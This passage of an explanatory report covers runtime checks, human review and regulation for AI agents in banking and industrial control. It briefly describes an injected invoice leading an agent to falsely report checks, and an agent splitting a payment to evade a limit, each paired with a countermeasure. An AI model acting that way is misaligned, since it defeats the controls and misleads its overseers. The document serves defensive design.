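The simplest protection is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If a payment-repair agent's login can't release money, a malicious invoice can't make the agent release any. An open standard from the Fintech Open Source Foundation includes this rule, according to *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a page by the vendor Akka. IMDA, Singapore's digital economy agency, also recommends identity management and access controls for agents in any sector.

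Permissions are usually coarse. For example, they may let a login send any payment or none. A runtime check can distinguish a $900 payment to a regular supplier from a $90,000 payment to an account nobody at the firm has used before.

### The four parts of SAFR

The most detailed proposal for such checks in finance is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published on 3 July 2026. Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa helped to write it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR is for agents that take actions, such as submitting trades or approving credit, so fast and in such volume that people cannot review every one.

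Under SAFR, each proposed action comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. It includes a trace of the agent's tool calls, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. Four components use the envelope (Rajah & Tann Asia, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, 2026).

| Component | What it does |
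|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches the agent to an entry in a register before any other check |
| Controls repository | Supplies the rules for the action, from regulation, the firm's policies, product terms and the user's instructions |
| Disposition engine | Tests the action against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes |
| Audit log | Keeps a record of every decision that nobody can alter without leaving evidence |

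The four outcomes are deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, and observe, which lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that affect the choice: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic correctly points out that a bank can't recognise unusual behaviour without a record of normal behaviour. Boksic's employer, Treblle, has a commercial interest in this point because it sells software for monitoring the connections between computer systems.

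SAFR includes ordinary controls, such as a cap on exposure, that always give the same answer for the same input. Its AI-specific controls, such as a test of whether the agent's evidence is good enough, often give only a probability, so they make mistakes. If one of them wrongly flagged 1% of good payments, a bank making 10,000 good payments a day would get 100 false alarms a day.

### A payment above the agent's limit

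Suppose a company's treasury agent may pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 at a time and $40,000 a day without approval. It has paid out $13,000 today and now proposes to pay $18,000 for pump parts. The example is made up, but the steps follow SAFR.

The agent's envelope gives the amount, the recipient's account and the reason for the payment. Its trace shows that the agent read the invoice, found the matching purchase order and looked up the supplier. The identity check confirms that the request comes from the registered treasury agent. If it came from an unknown agent, the process would stop at this check.

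The controls repository then supplies the rules for supplier payments. The supplier is on the approved list, and sanctions screening finds no match. The payment would bring the day's total to $31,000, which is within the daily cap, but it is $8,000 over the $10,000 limit for a single payment. The company requires approval above that limit, so the disposition engine escalates the payment and no money moves. If the company had made the limit an absolute maximum, the engine would have denied the payment.

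Boksic lists what the audit log has to record. For this payment, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Envelope | The $18,000 request exactly as the agent submitted it, with its trace |
| Mandate | Approved suppliers only; $10,000 per payment and $40,000 per day without approval |
| Rules applied | Supplier list, sanctions and daily cap passed; single-payment limit exceeded |
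| Outcome | Escalate |
| Basis | $8,000 over the limit, and hard to recover once paid |
| Time taken | Milliseconds for each automatic stage |

The white paper criticises how firms now escalate cases, which may be only by an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record. Under SAFR, the treasurer would receive the evidence in a standard form. The software should also repeat the checks after the treasurer approves the payment, because the supplier may have come off the approved list while the request was waiting.

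The agent might not wait for the treasurer. When a harness rejects a request, the model often tries another approach. It could propose two payments of $9,000, each below the single-payment limit and together within the daily cap. To prevent this, the company needs another rule that adds up all payments for the same invoice.

### SAFR's status and its weak points

SAFR is an industry proposal, not a supervisory requirement. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the framework doesn't set out the regulator's current expectations or indicate future ones. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS made no commitment and gave no timeline when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory. Banks therefore don't have to follow SAFR, and adopting it doesn't give their agents official approval.

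Companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth-management document review and drafting client material. Public accounts of this work don't include how many harmful actions the checks stopped or how many good ones they delayed. Many banks still run AI only as pilots in controlled environments, Bryan Keasberry of the compliance-software company Fenergo told The Business Times. American firms are building similar products. Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched one in May 2026 with human approval, audit trails and an off switch. By August, two institutions were testing it, PYMNTS reported.

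The white paper acknowledges a serious weakness in the envelope. An attacker could get an agent to submit one that is false but consistent. For example, hidden text in an invoice might lead the agent to report that it had checked the supplier's bank account when it hadn't. The amount, the supplier's name and the reason could all look right.

How a firm installs SAFR affects this risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agent can produce the governance record itself, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to other systems. A gateway has less information about the agent's reasons, but it can record which calls the agent made. If the envelope lists a supplier check that the gateway has no record of, the software can block the payment. Using both methods would be safer than relying on the agent's record alone.

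### Safety functions in a plant

Factories had automatic protection long before language models. A safety function is an independent mechanism that brings equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. On a gas furnace, for example, one controller adjusts the burner to maintain the target temperature. A separate cut-off, with its own thermometer and valve, shuts off the gas if the furnace gets too hot, regardless of why the controller failed.

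Suppose the agent directing the controller would overheat the furnace once a year without the cut-off, and the cut-off fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the furnace will overheat dangerously about once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose the agent and the cut-off use the same thermometer, and one in 20 of the agent's dangerous commands happens because that thermometer reads too low. The cut-off will miss all of those, however well built it is, so the furnace will overheat about once every 20 years. This is why engineers avoid giving a safety function the same sensors, computers or software as the system it guards, and why an agent shouldn't have a login that can change the cut-off's settings.

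A good safety function doesn't make an unreliable agent acceptable. If the agent would overheat the furnace once a day, the furnace would still overheat about once every three years even with the independent cut-off.

### The failure rates that IEC 61508 allows

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as the furnace cut-off, the standard limits the average probability that it will fail when needed. For one that works often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

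| Level | Probability of failure when needed, for rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

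The error rates measured for language models are far too high for continuous use. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o chose correctly more than 99% of the time on a simple control task. A model that made one decision a minute and got 1% of them wrong would make 0.6 errors an hour. Even if only one error in 1,000 were dangerous, it would cause 0.0006 dangerous failures an hour, 60 times the maximum for SIL 1 and 6,000 times the maximum for SIL 3.

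A 1% error rate comes closer to the requirements for safety functions that are rarely used, where it would fall within the band for SIL 1, the weakest level. But a safety function has to work in an emergency, and a model's average error rate on routine cases is a poor guide to how it will perform in one. In Xia's laboratory tests, GPT-4o got 59% of the exceptions wrong. It made no errors after fine-tuning, but those results still can't rule out an error rate of up to 9%, which is barely within SIL 1 and far from SIL 2.

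Besides a low error rate, IEC 61508 has requirements for how engineers specify, design and verify the safety function, because a design fault will cause the same failure every time the same conditions occur. Engineers can't list and examine the ways a language model with billions of parameters fails, as they can for a relay.

By the 3/n rule for error-free trials, supporting a claim to SIL 1 in continuous use by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. SIL 3 would take about 3,400 years. A firm could save time by running thousands of copies of the model in simulation, but the claim would then depend on whether the simulator included the right emergencies.

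Better models will reduce the error rates, and the newest ones would probably do much better on Xia's exceptions. For now, the sensible arrangement is the one at the Fadhili gas plant, where the AI agents work through the existing control system and the plant's own safety functions still apply.

### Validators and digital twins

A safety function responds once equipment is close to danger. A plant can also check the agent's proposal before it reaches the controller. Vyas and Mercangöz describe such a design in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025). One agent plans, another chooses control actions, and a validator checks both outputs. When a proposal fails the check, a component called a reprompter sends it back to the model for another attempt.

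On the furnace, the agent might propose raising the burner from 60% to 75% of full power. If the validator allows changes of at most five percentage points, it rejects the proposal and the reprompter gives the model the reason. The agent then proposes 65%, which passes. The plant also needs a limit on the number of attempts and a conventional controller that takes over when the agent reaches that limit.

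The 2024 study tested this kind of loop. Reprompting raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, from 60% to 85%, which still left about one decision in seven wrong. Retrying helps only if the validator can detect a bad proposal. A validator that is itself a language model may miss the same errors as the agent, much as the faulty checks in PLCWorld passed a faulty program.

Some mistakes depend on how the equipment will respond, so a fixed rule can't catch them. A digital twin can simulate the action first. For example, 65% power may be safe when the furnace is full of cold metal but too hot when it is nearly empty. The twin would start from the furnace's current load, predict the temperature over the next half hour and reject the change if the prediction went above the limit.

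The prediction is only as accurate as the twin. If the burner has worn since engineers built the model, the twin may show a setting as safe when it would overheat the real furnace. Xia, whose agents worked through a twin, lists this dependence on precise digital models as a limitation and still wants people to intervene in safety-critical conditions. The simulation also takes time, and the furnace may change while it runs.

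Giving the agent less direct control is another safeguard. Damarla and Zhu cite a 2026 water-tank experiment in which a language model did much better at tuning a conventional controller than at controlling the tank directly. The conventional controller can still respond quickly while the model works out its next suggestion.

### Holding a payment and stopping a machine

A bank can usually hold a suspicious payment while somebody examines it. It may also be able to reverse some mistaken payments, such as card payments, but wire transfers and instant payments are generally final once they settle. Holding a payment can do harm, for example by preventing a company from paying its staff on time, but it is normally the safer choice when automatic checks can't establish whether the payment is correct.

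In a plant, a command may cause immediate harm that no later command can undo, such as a press closing on someone's hand. SAFR's "observe" outcome would suit few commands to machinery, because the machine will already have moved by the time anyone sees the flag.

Stopping a machine isn't always safe. A chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops, and a crane has to keep holding its load when it loses power. Rejecting a command can also be dangerous if the process needs action within the next minute. So a check on an industrial agent needs a tested response for each situation, such as keeping the last setting, switching to a conventional controller or shutting the equipment down in a particular order. Sending the decision to a person works only if the process will stay safe until that person responds.

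### What the checks miss

A runtime check can confirm that an action is permitted without confirming that it is correct. A payment agent that picks the wrong York and a maintenance agent that drafts a work order for the wrong bearing would both pass every check on their identity and permissions. Stricter limits don't solve this, because most wrong actions look like ordinary ones. To catch them, someone has to compare each action with an independent source, such as the original invoice or a second sensor.

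Bad data can defeat a check that works as designed. If a fraudster has already changed a supplier's account number in the company's records, both the agent and the checking software will find that the account matches. If a thermometer has drifted and reads 20 degrees too low, a validator and a digital twin that rely on it will both approve settings that are 20 degrees too hot.

Harm can also build up over many small steps. An agent that raises a furnace's temperature by two degrees every hour will raise it by 48 degrees in a day, even if each change is within the limit for a single step. The software can prevent this by also limiting the total change per day, just as a cap on the total paid on each invoice prevents an agent from splitting a payment to get around a limit. This is harder when the steps are taken by agents at different firms. If 50 funds' agents all sell the same bond on the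 same morning, the price may collapse even though each agent stays within its own limits. Akka reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, counts such correlated behaviour among the risks to the financial system.

Finally, an attacker may take over a tool that already passes the checks. In the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, hackers hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). An identity check offers little protection here, because the request comes from the registered tool. A limit on how much money the tool can move would still apply, unless the attacker could use the tool to raise it.

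## Human approval and supervision

Automatic checks miss actions that are permitted but wrong, so firms rely on people to catch them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But people often approve an agent's mistakes, especially when the agent is usually right.

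### Four forms of supervision

A firm can have people approve each action an agent takes, check a sample of its actions, handle the cases it passes on, or monitor the results afterwards. One agent may need different kinds of supervision for different tasks.

| Form | Suits | Bank example | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Costly or irreversible actions | Releasing a large wire transfer | Loading a new program into a machine's controller |
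| Reviewing a sample | Frequent, similar actions that staff can correct later | Checking 50 of the day's 1,000 address corrections | Checking one in 20 of the fault codes an agent assigns to old work orders |
| Handling exceptions | Routine work in which software can recognise the hard cases | Deciding on a new client whose documents conflict | Deciding on a pump alarm that matches no known fault |
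| Monitoring afterwards | Small, reversible actions, or ones too fast for a person | Watching complaints and reversals for small fee refunds | Watching the energy use of a fan that an agent adjusts within a fixed band |

Only approval has a person review every action before it takes effect. Checking a random sample mainly measures how often the agent is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 corrections are wrong and staff check 50, they will catch one mistake on average and miss the other 19.

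Exception handling works only if the hard cases are identified. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, most models' confidence was about as good as chance at identifying them. It is safer to add fixed triggers, such as an amount above a limit or a missing sensor reading.

McKinsey recommends that a person authorise decisions about credit, fraud cases and privileged access to systems, Infobae reported. For medium-risk work, it recommends reviewing samples chosen by documented criteria, and for low-risk work, reviewing exceptions and monitoring continuously. McKinsey would have people approve the agent's actions at first and relax this requirement once the bank has validated the agent's performance, including on unusual cases.

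### How much work 1,000 proposals make

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take about 33 hours a day, or almost five people working seven hours each. If 2% of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they stop 14 mistakes and miss six every day.

The two minutes, the 2% and the 70% are assumptions, and a firm would have to measure its own. The table shows what happens when these figures change, and its other rates are also assumptions.

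| Situation | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Mistakes that pass | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 70% | 6 | 33 hours |
| Reviewers rush, at 30 seconds each | 20 | 30% | 14 | 8 hours |
| The agent improves and reviewers stay alert | 5 | 70% | 1.5 | 33 hours |
| The agent improves and reviewers relax | 5 | 20% | 4 | 33 hours |

In the last row, the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes as at the start, but the number that pass review falls by only a third. The reviewers' job has also become much duller, because each reviewer now meets a wrong proposal about once every 400 minutes, or roughly once a working day, instead of once every 100 minutes.

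Agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day and two minutes per review, the difference is about three hours of work a day.

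*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce work faster than people can review it. People begin to review by reflex, and this may happen unnoticed, long before anything fails.

### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers in chemical plants and similar industries automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

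Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do this kind of monitoring. Making operators keep a log is a poor substitute, since they can copy down a reading without taking it in.

Taking over is harder because skills fade without practice. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, where an experienced one would bring it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, when more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. The most reliable automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely have to take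 over and so get little practice.

A payments reviewer keeps getting new cases, unlike an operator watching a quiet screen. But mistakes are still rare, and a clerk who only approves corrections gets little practice at working out an address alone. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make matters worse by producing long records of their work and repeatedly asking for approval. The paper reviews other research but reports no new measurements.

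Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested how better AI affects recruiters and found that they were more likely to put in less effort when its advice was very good. Dell'Acqua suggests that a worse AI may sometimes produce better results overall. That approach would suit a payments department poorly, because a worse AI would also make more mistakes for people to catch.

### Experiments with people who check agents

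In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had faults that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had faults that the supplied checks didn't detect in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. For 79% of the faults they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

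A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. The agent failed in two thirds of the tasks, so people reviewing an agent that is wrong 2% of the time might well be less alert.

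A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often pointed out that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

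None of these participants was checking payments or running a plant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Studies of bank staff are closer to the work this report covers, but they involve conventional prediction models that advise on one decision at a time.

### What bank staff add to an AI's advice

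*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 small-business loans at a Chinese lender. An AI recommended the terms of each loan, and one of 24 loan officers met the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan with the officers' decisions and an estimated 12,109 yuan with the AI's recommendations alone. But the officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. They added less value at peak hours and around national holidays, when they were probably tired.

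Much of the average gain in profit came from the officers approving larger loans than the AI recommended, so it doesn't prove that they had better judgement. The researchers also had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the AI's terms. But the officers added more value when they used information that the AI lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help.

Knowing when to disagree is at least as important as being willing to. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions on loan applications together than either did alone. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the factors behind a recommendation helped evaluators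 notice when it contradicted itself. A language model's explanation may be less helpful, because it can sound plausible when the decision is wrong, as GPT-4o's did in Xia's laboratory.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some saw advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice, even though the researchers had told them which AI could lead to discrimination. But participants chose the applicant the AI had graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always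 following the AI. The researchers concluded that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm rather than blind trust in it.

Having a person involved can make clients trust advice more without making it more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers at a large German savings bank could revise an AI's advice on investing in personal loans. Accuracy fell by three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Customers still followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's alone, especially for risky investments. They benefited in this experiment, but customers would also trust a banker who had approved bad advice without reading it.

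### How to test whether approval is real

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether their screen shows the specific account or record that an action will change.

Each of these measures can mislead:

- **Time.** An approval after two seconds is almost certainly a reflex, but a slow one may only mean that the reviewer went for coffee. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people took 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of the extra time probably went on the repair.
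- **Activity.** Keystrokes are a poor measure of attention. The same participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed a silent fault, perhaps because they were reading.
- **Edits.** Reviewers may change wording and miss a wrong account number. They may also leave a mistake alone if correcting it is a nuisance. In an experiment with 2,784 people cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.
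- **Rejections.** If 2% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. A high approval rate by itself therefore doesn't prove that nobody is reading.

A more direct test is to insert wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. The software must block any they approve, so no money moves and no technician removes a working part. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones. At a bank, one might be a country code that is valid but belongs to a different York from the one intended. At a plant, it might be a work order for the pump next to the faulty one.

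If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted mistakes, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. A bank that planted ten mistakes a day would reach 200 in 20 working days.

The catch rate also lets a firm estimate how many real mistakes it misses. If reviewers correctly reject 14 real proposals a day and catch 70% of planted mistakes, the agent is probably making about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 mistakes a day, of which six get through. The estimate will be too low if planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones.

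Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting ten mistakes among 1,000 proposals would raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to about 3%. That seems tolerable if reviewers know the firm runs such tests and promptly learn the result of each.

### Why reflexive approval means a higher tier

Hsu and colleagues reclassify a T2 deployment as T3 if its reviewers approve everything by reflex, because the agent is then making the decisions and the person only adds a delay. Reviewers who don't check proposals won't stop a bad one, even though they have the power to reject it.

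T3 may even be too generous a rating. A T3 agent hands difficult cases to a person, but a firm that expects people to approve everything may never have built that handover. Its agent would then have neither careful approval nor a way to ask for help, which is close to status U, the status for deployments with no specified fallback.

To keep a deployment at T2, Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when a proposal meets certain risk triggers. For example, a reviewer could be shown the original invoice and have to enter the supplier's country before seeing the agent's answer. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this kind of deliberate friction, along with rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. An extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 proposals a day adds more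 than eight hours of work, so it makes sense to reserve friction for the riskier ones.

### Handing over at night or in an emergency

An agent can work all night, but the person who takes over at 2 a.m. may have been asleep or busy with something else. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once doesn't have time for this and must decide with very little information.

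A useful handover message is short. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study found the agent's full record wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. These two invented messages show what the person needs to know.

| Question | Bank | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | 300 payments arrived in an unfamiliar format | A cooling valve is almost fully open, although the temperature looks normal |
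| What has the agent done? | Corrected 40 and held 260 | Opened the valve from 50% to 90% over three hours |
| What is uncertain? | Whether the 40 corrections are right | Whether a pump is failing or a pipe is blocked |
| What is in control now? | The agent has stopped, and all 300 payments are on hold | A conventional controller |
| When must someone decide? | By 6 a.m., because some of the payments are wages | Within 50 minutes, before the temperature reaches its limit |
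| What happens if nobody answers? | The payments stay on hold and the system calls a second person | The unit shuts down in a tested sequence |

Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Here, the temperature stays normal until the valve can't open any further, so the system needs alarms for both unusual adjustments and unusual temperatures.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with a support panel in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. The panel gives operators the cause of a predicted failure and a short procedure, even before an alarm sounds. This could save minutes, but a wrong diagnosis could send the operator to the wrong equipment, so the panel should also show the readings on which the diagnosis is based.

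The equipment has to stay safe for as long as the handover takes. If the person needs two minutes to notice the alert, ten to reach the controls, 20 to understand the situation and five to act, the handover takes 37 minutes. The plant in the table has 50 minutes, so the handover could work. If it had only 30, the system would have to respond by itself.

Bainbridge drew similar distinctions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An operator who has practised on a realistic simulator may be able to respond to a failure that takes minutes to develop, but one that takes seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Operators could also keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand briefly in each shift. A bank could similarly have clerks repair some payments without seeing the agent's answer.

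### When a system without live approval is safer

A T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent with an inattentive supervisor. Software applies a limit the same way at 2 a.m. as at noon, and designers may leave out a limit because they expect a supervisor to catch the problem.

The argument holds when software can measure what would make an action harmful and the system can reach a safe state before harm occurs. The limits also have to cover the total effect of many small actions, and someone has to monitor the results.

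Suppose a bank's agent can refund fees of up to $100 and makes 20 wrong refunds among 1,000 a day. Without human approval, the bank loses at most $2,000 a day. Reviewers who caught 70% of the mistakes would save at most $1,400 of that and spend 33 hours doing it. If they spent those hours on the bank's 100 largest payments instead, they would have 20 minutes for each. Removing approval for small refunds could therefore make the bank safer overall.

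Adding an attentive reviewer to the same limits would be safer still, so the argument is only against relying on approval as the main safeguard. That argument fails where software can't recognise the harm. For example, a spending cap can't detect that an agent has turned down a creditworthy applicant. The argument also fails where there is no safe state to move to, as with an aircraft in flight. In these cases, a firm needs reviewers with enough time and skill to disagree with the agent, and it should give the agent only as much work as they can review properly.

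## What regulators require of firms that use agents

Regulators have written few binding rules specifically for AI agents. Financial regulators mostly hold a firm to the same duties it would have if its staff did the work. By contrast, European machinery law requires manufacturers to show that certain AI-based equipment is safe before they sell it.

### Model risk management in US banks

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone uses it for the wrong purpose. Model risk management means finding and limiting this risk.

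The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's borrowers will default. Before the bank uses it, experts check its conceptual soundness by examining whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. They also analyze outcomes by comparing its predictions with what happened to real borrowers. If 4% defaulted, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. Staff keep monitoring the model in use because a recession or a new kind of customer can make a good model inaccurate.

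The guidance also describes "effective challenge", or criticism by people who have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing in the bank to get them fixed. How much checking a model needs depends on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for.

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

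### Why agents fall outside the guidance

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Banks therefore still have to govern their agents, but the agencies haven't told them how to validate one.

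A single loan application can involve both kinds of system. For example, an agent might read an applicant's payslips and enter the income into a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent enters $84,000 instead of $48,000, even a thoroughly validated model will produce the wrong score.

A bank could still use the old methods. Outcomes analysis would work well for a payment-repair agent, because staff can check its corrections. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess, because nobody can list the assumptions inside a language model as they can for a simple loan-default model. For models that are hard to interpret, the guidance accepts comparisons with other models as a more practical check.

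Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks for AI and that regulators should consider whether their guidance was "fit for the future", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would also ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still planned in July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has issued a separate request, which mentions agentic AI, about its examinations of banks' computer systems. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners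 can tell badly managed technology from properly controlled experiments.

### What examiners have been asking

Examiners were already asking banks about AI before the request for information. In June 2026, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The regulators were also asking about human oversight, vendors and their subcontractors, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that shut a system down.

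A longer version of the story, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, adds that examiners were especially concerned about systems exceeding their intended task or access. An agent might stay within its permissions and still infer something confidential by combining records from several systems, and a list of permitted files wouldn't reveal this.

By October the questions were more clearly about agents. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the three federal agencies asked what limits banks set, who approved an agent's actions, whether the bank could trace the agent's decisions and how staff could shut it down. The sources again said that the regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. All of this comes from anonymous accounts of private conversations,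 though the OCC's next publication addressed many of the same topics.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC became the first federal bank regulator to publish a supervisory framework specifically for AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order, but it covers ordinary language-model agents as well as anything more advanced. OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge an agent by what could happen if it fails rather than by how sophisticated its technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

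Examiners can use seven factors to place an agent in one of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists them as the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (for example, whether the bank or a vendor built the system). Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 1 is the most critical and Tier 4 the least. The autonomy tiers run the other way, from T0 up to T4, so an agent that moves customers' money without approval could be T4 for autonomy and Tier 1 for risk.

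The OCC suggests that banks state an agent's limits in terms that somebody can test. For example, a bank can check "may correct a country code but may not release a payment" against what the agent's login permits, while "helps with customer payments" is too vague to check. Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a failure of control even if the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This rule is sensible because an agent that releases a correct payment without permission could later release a wrong one.

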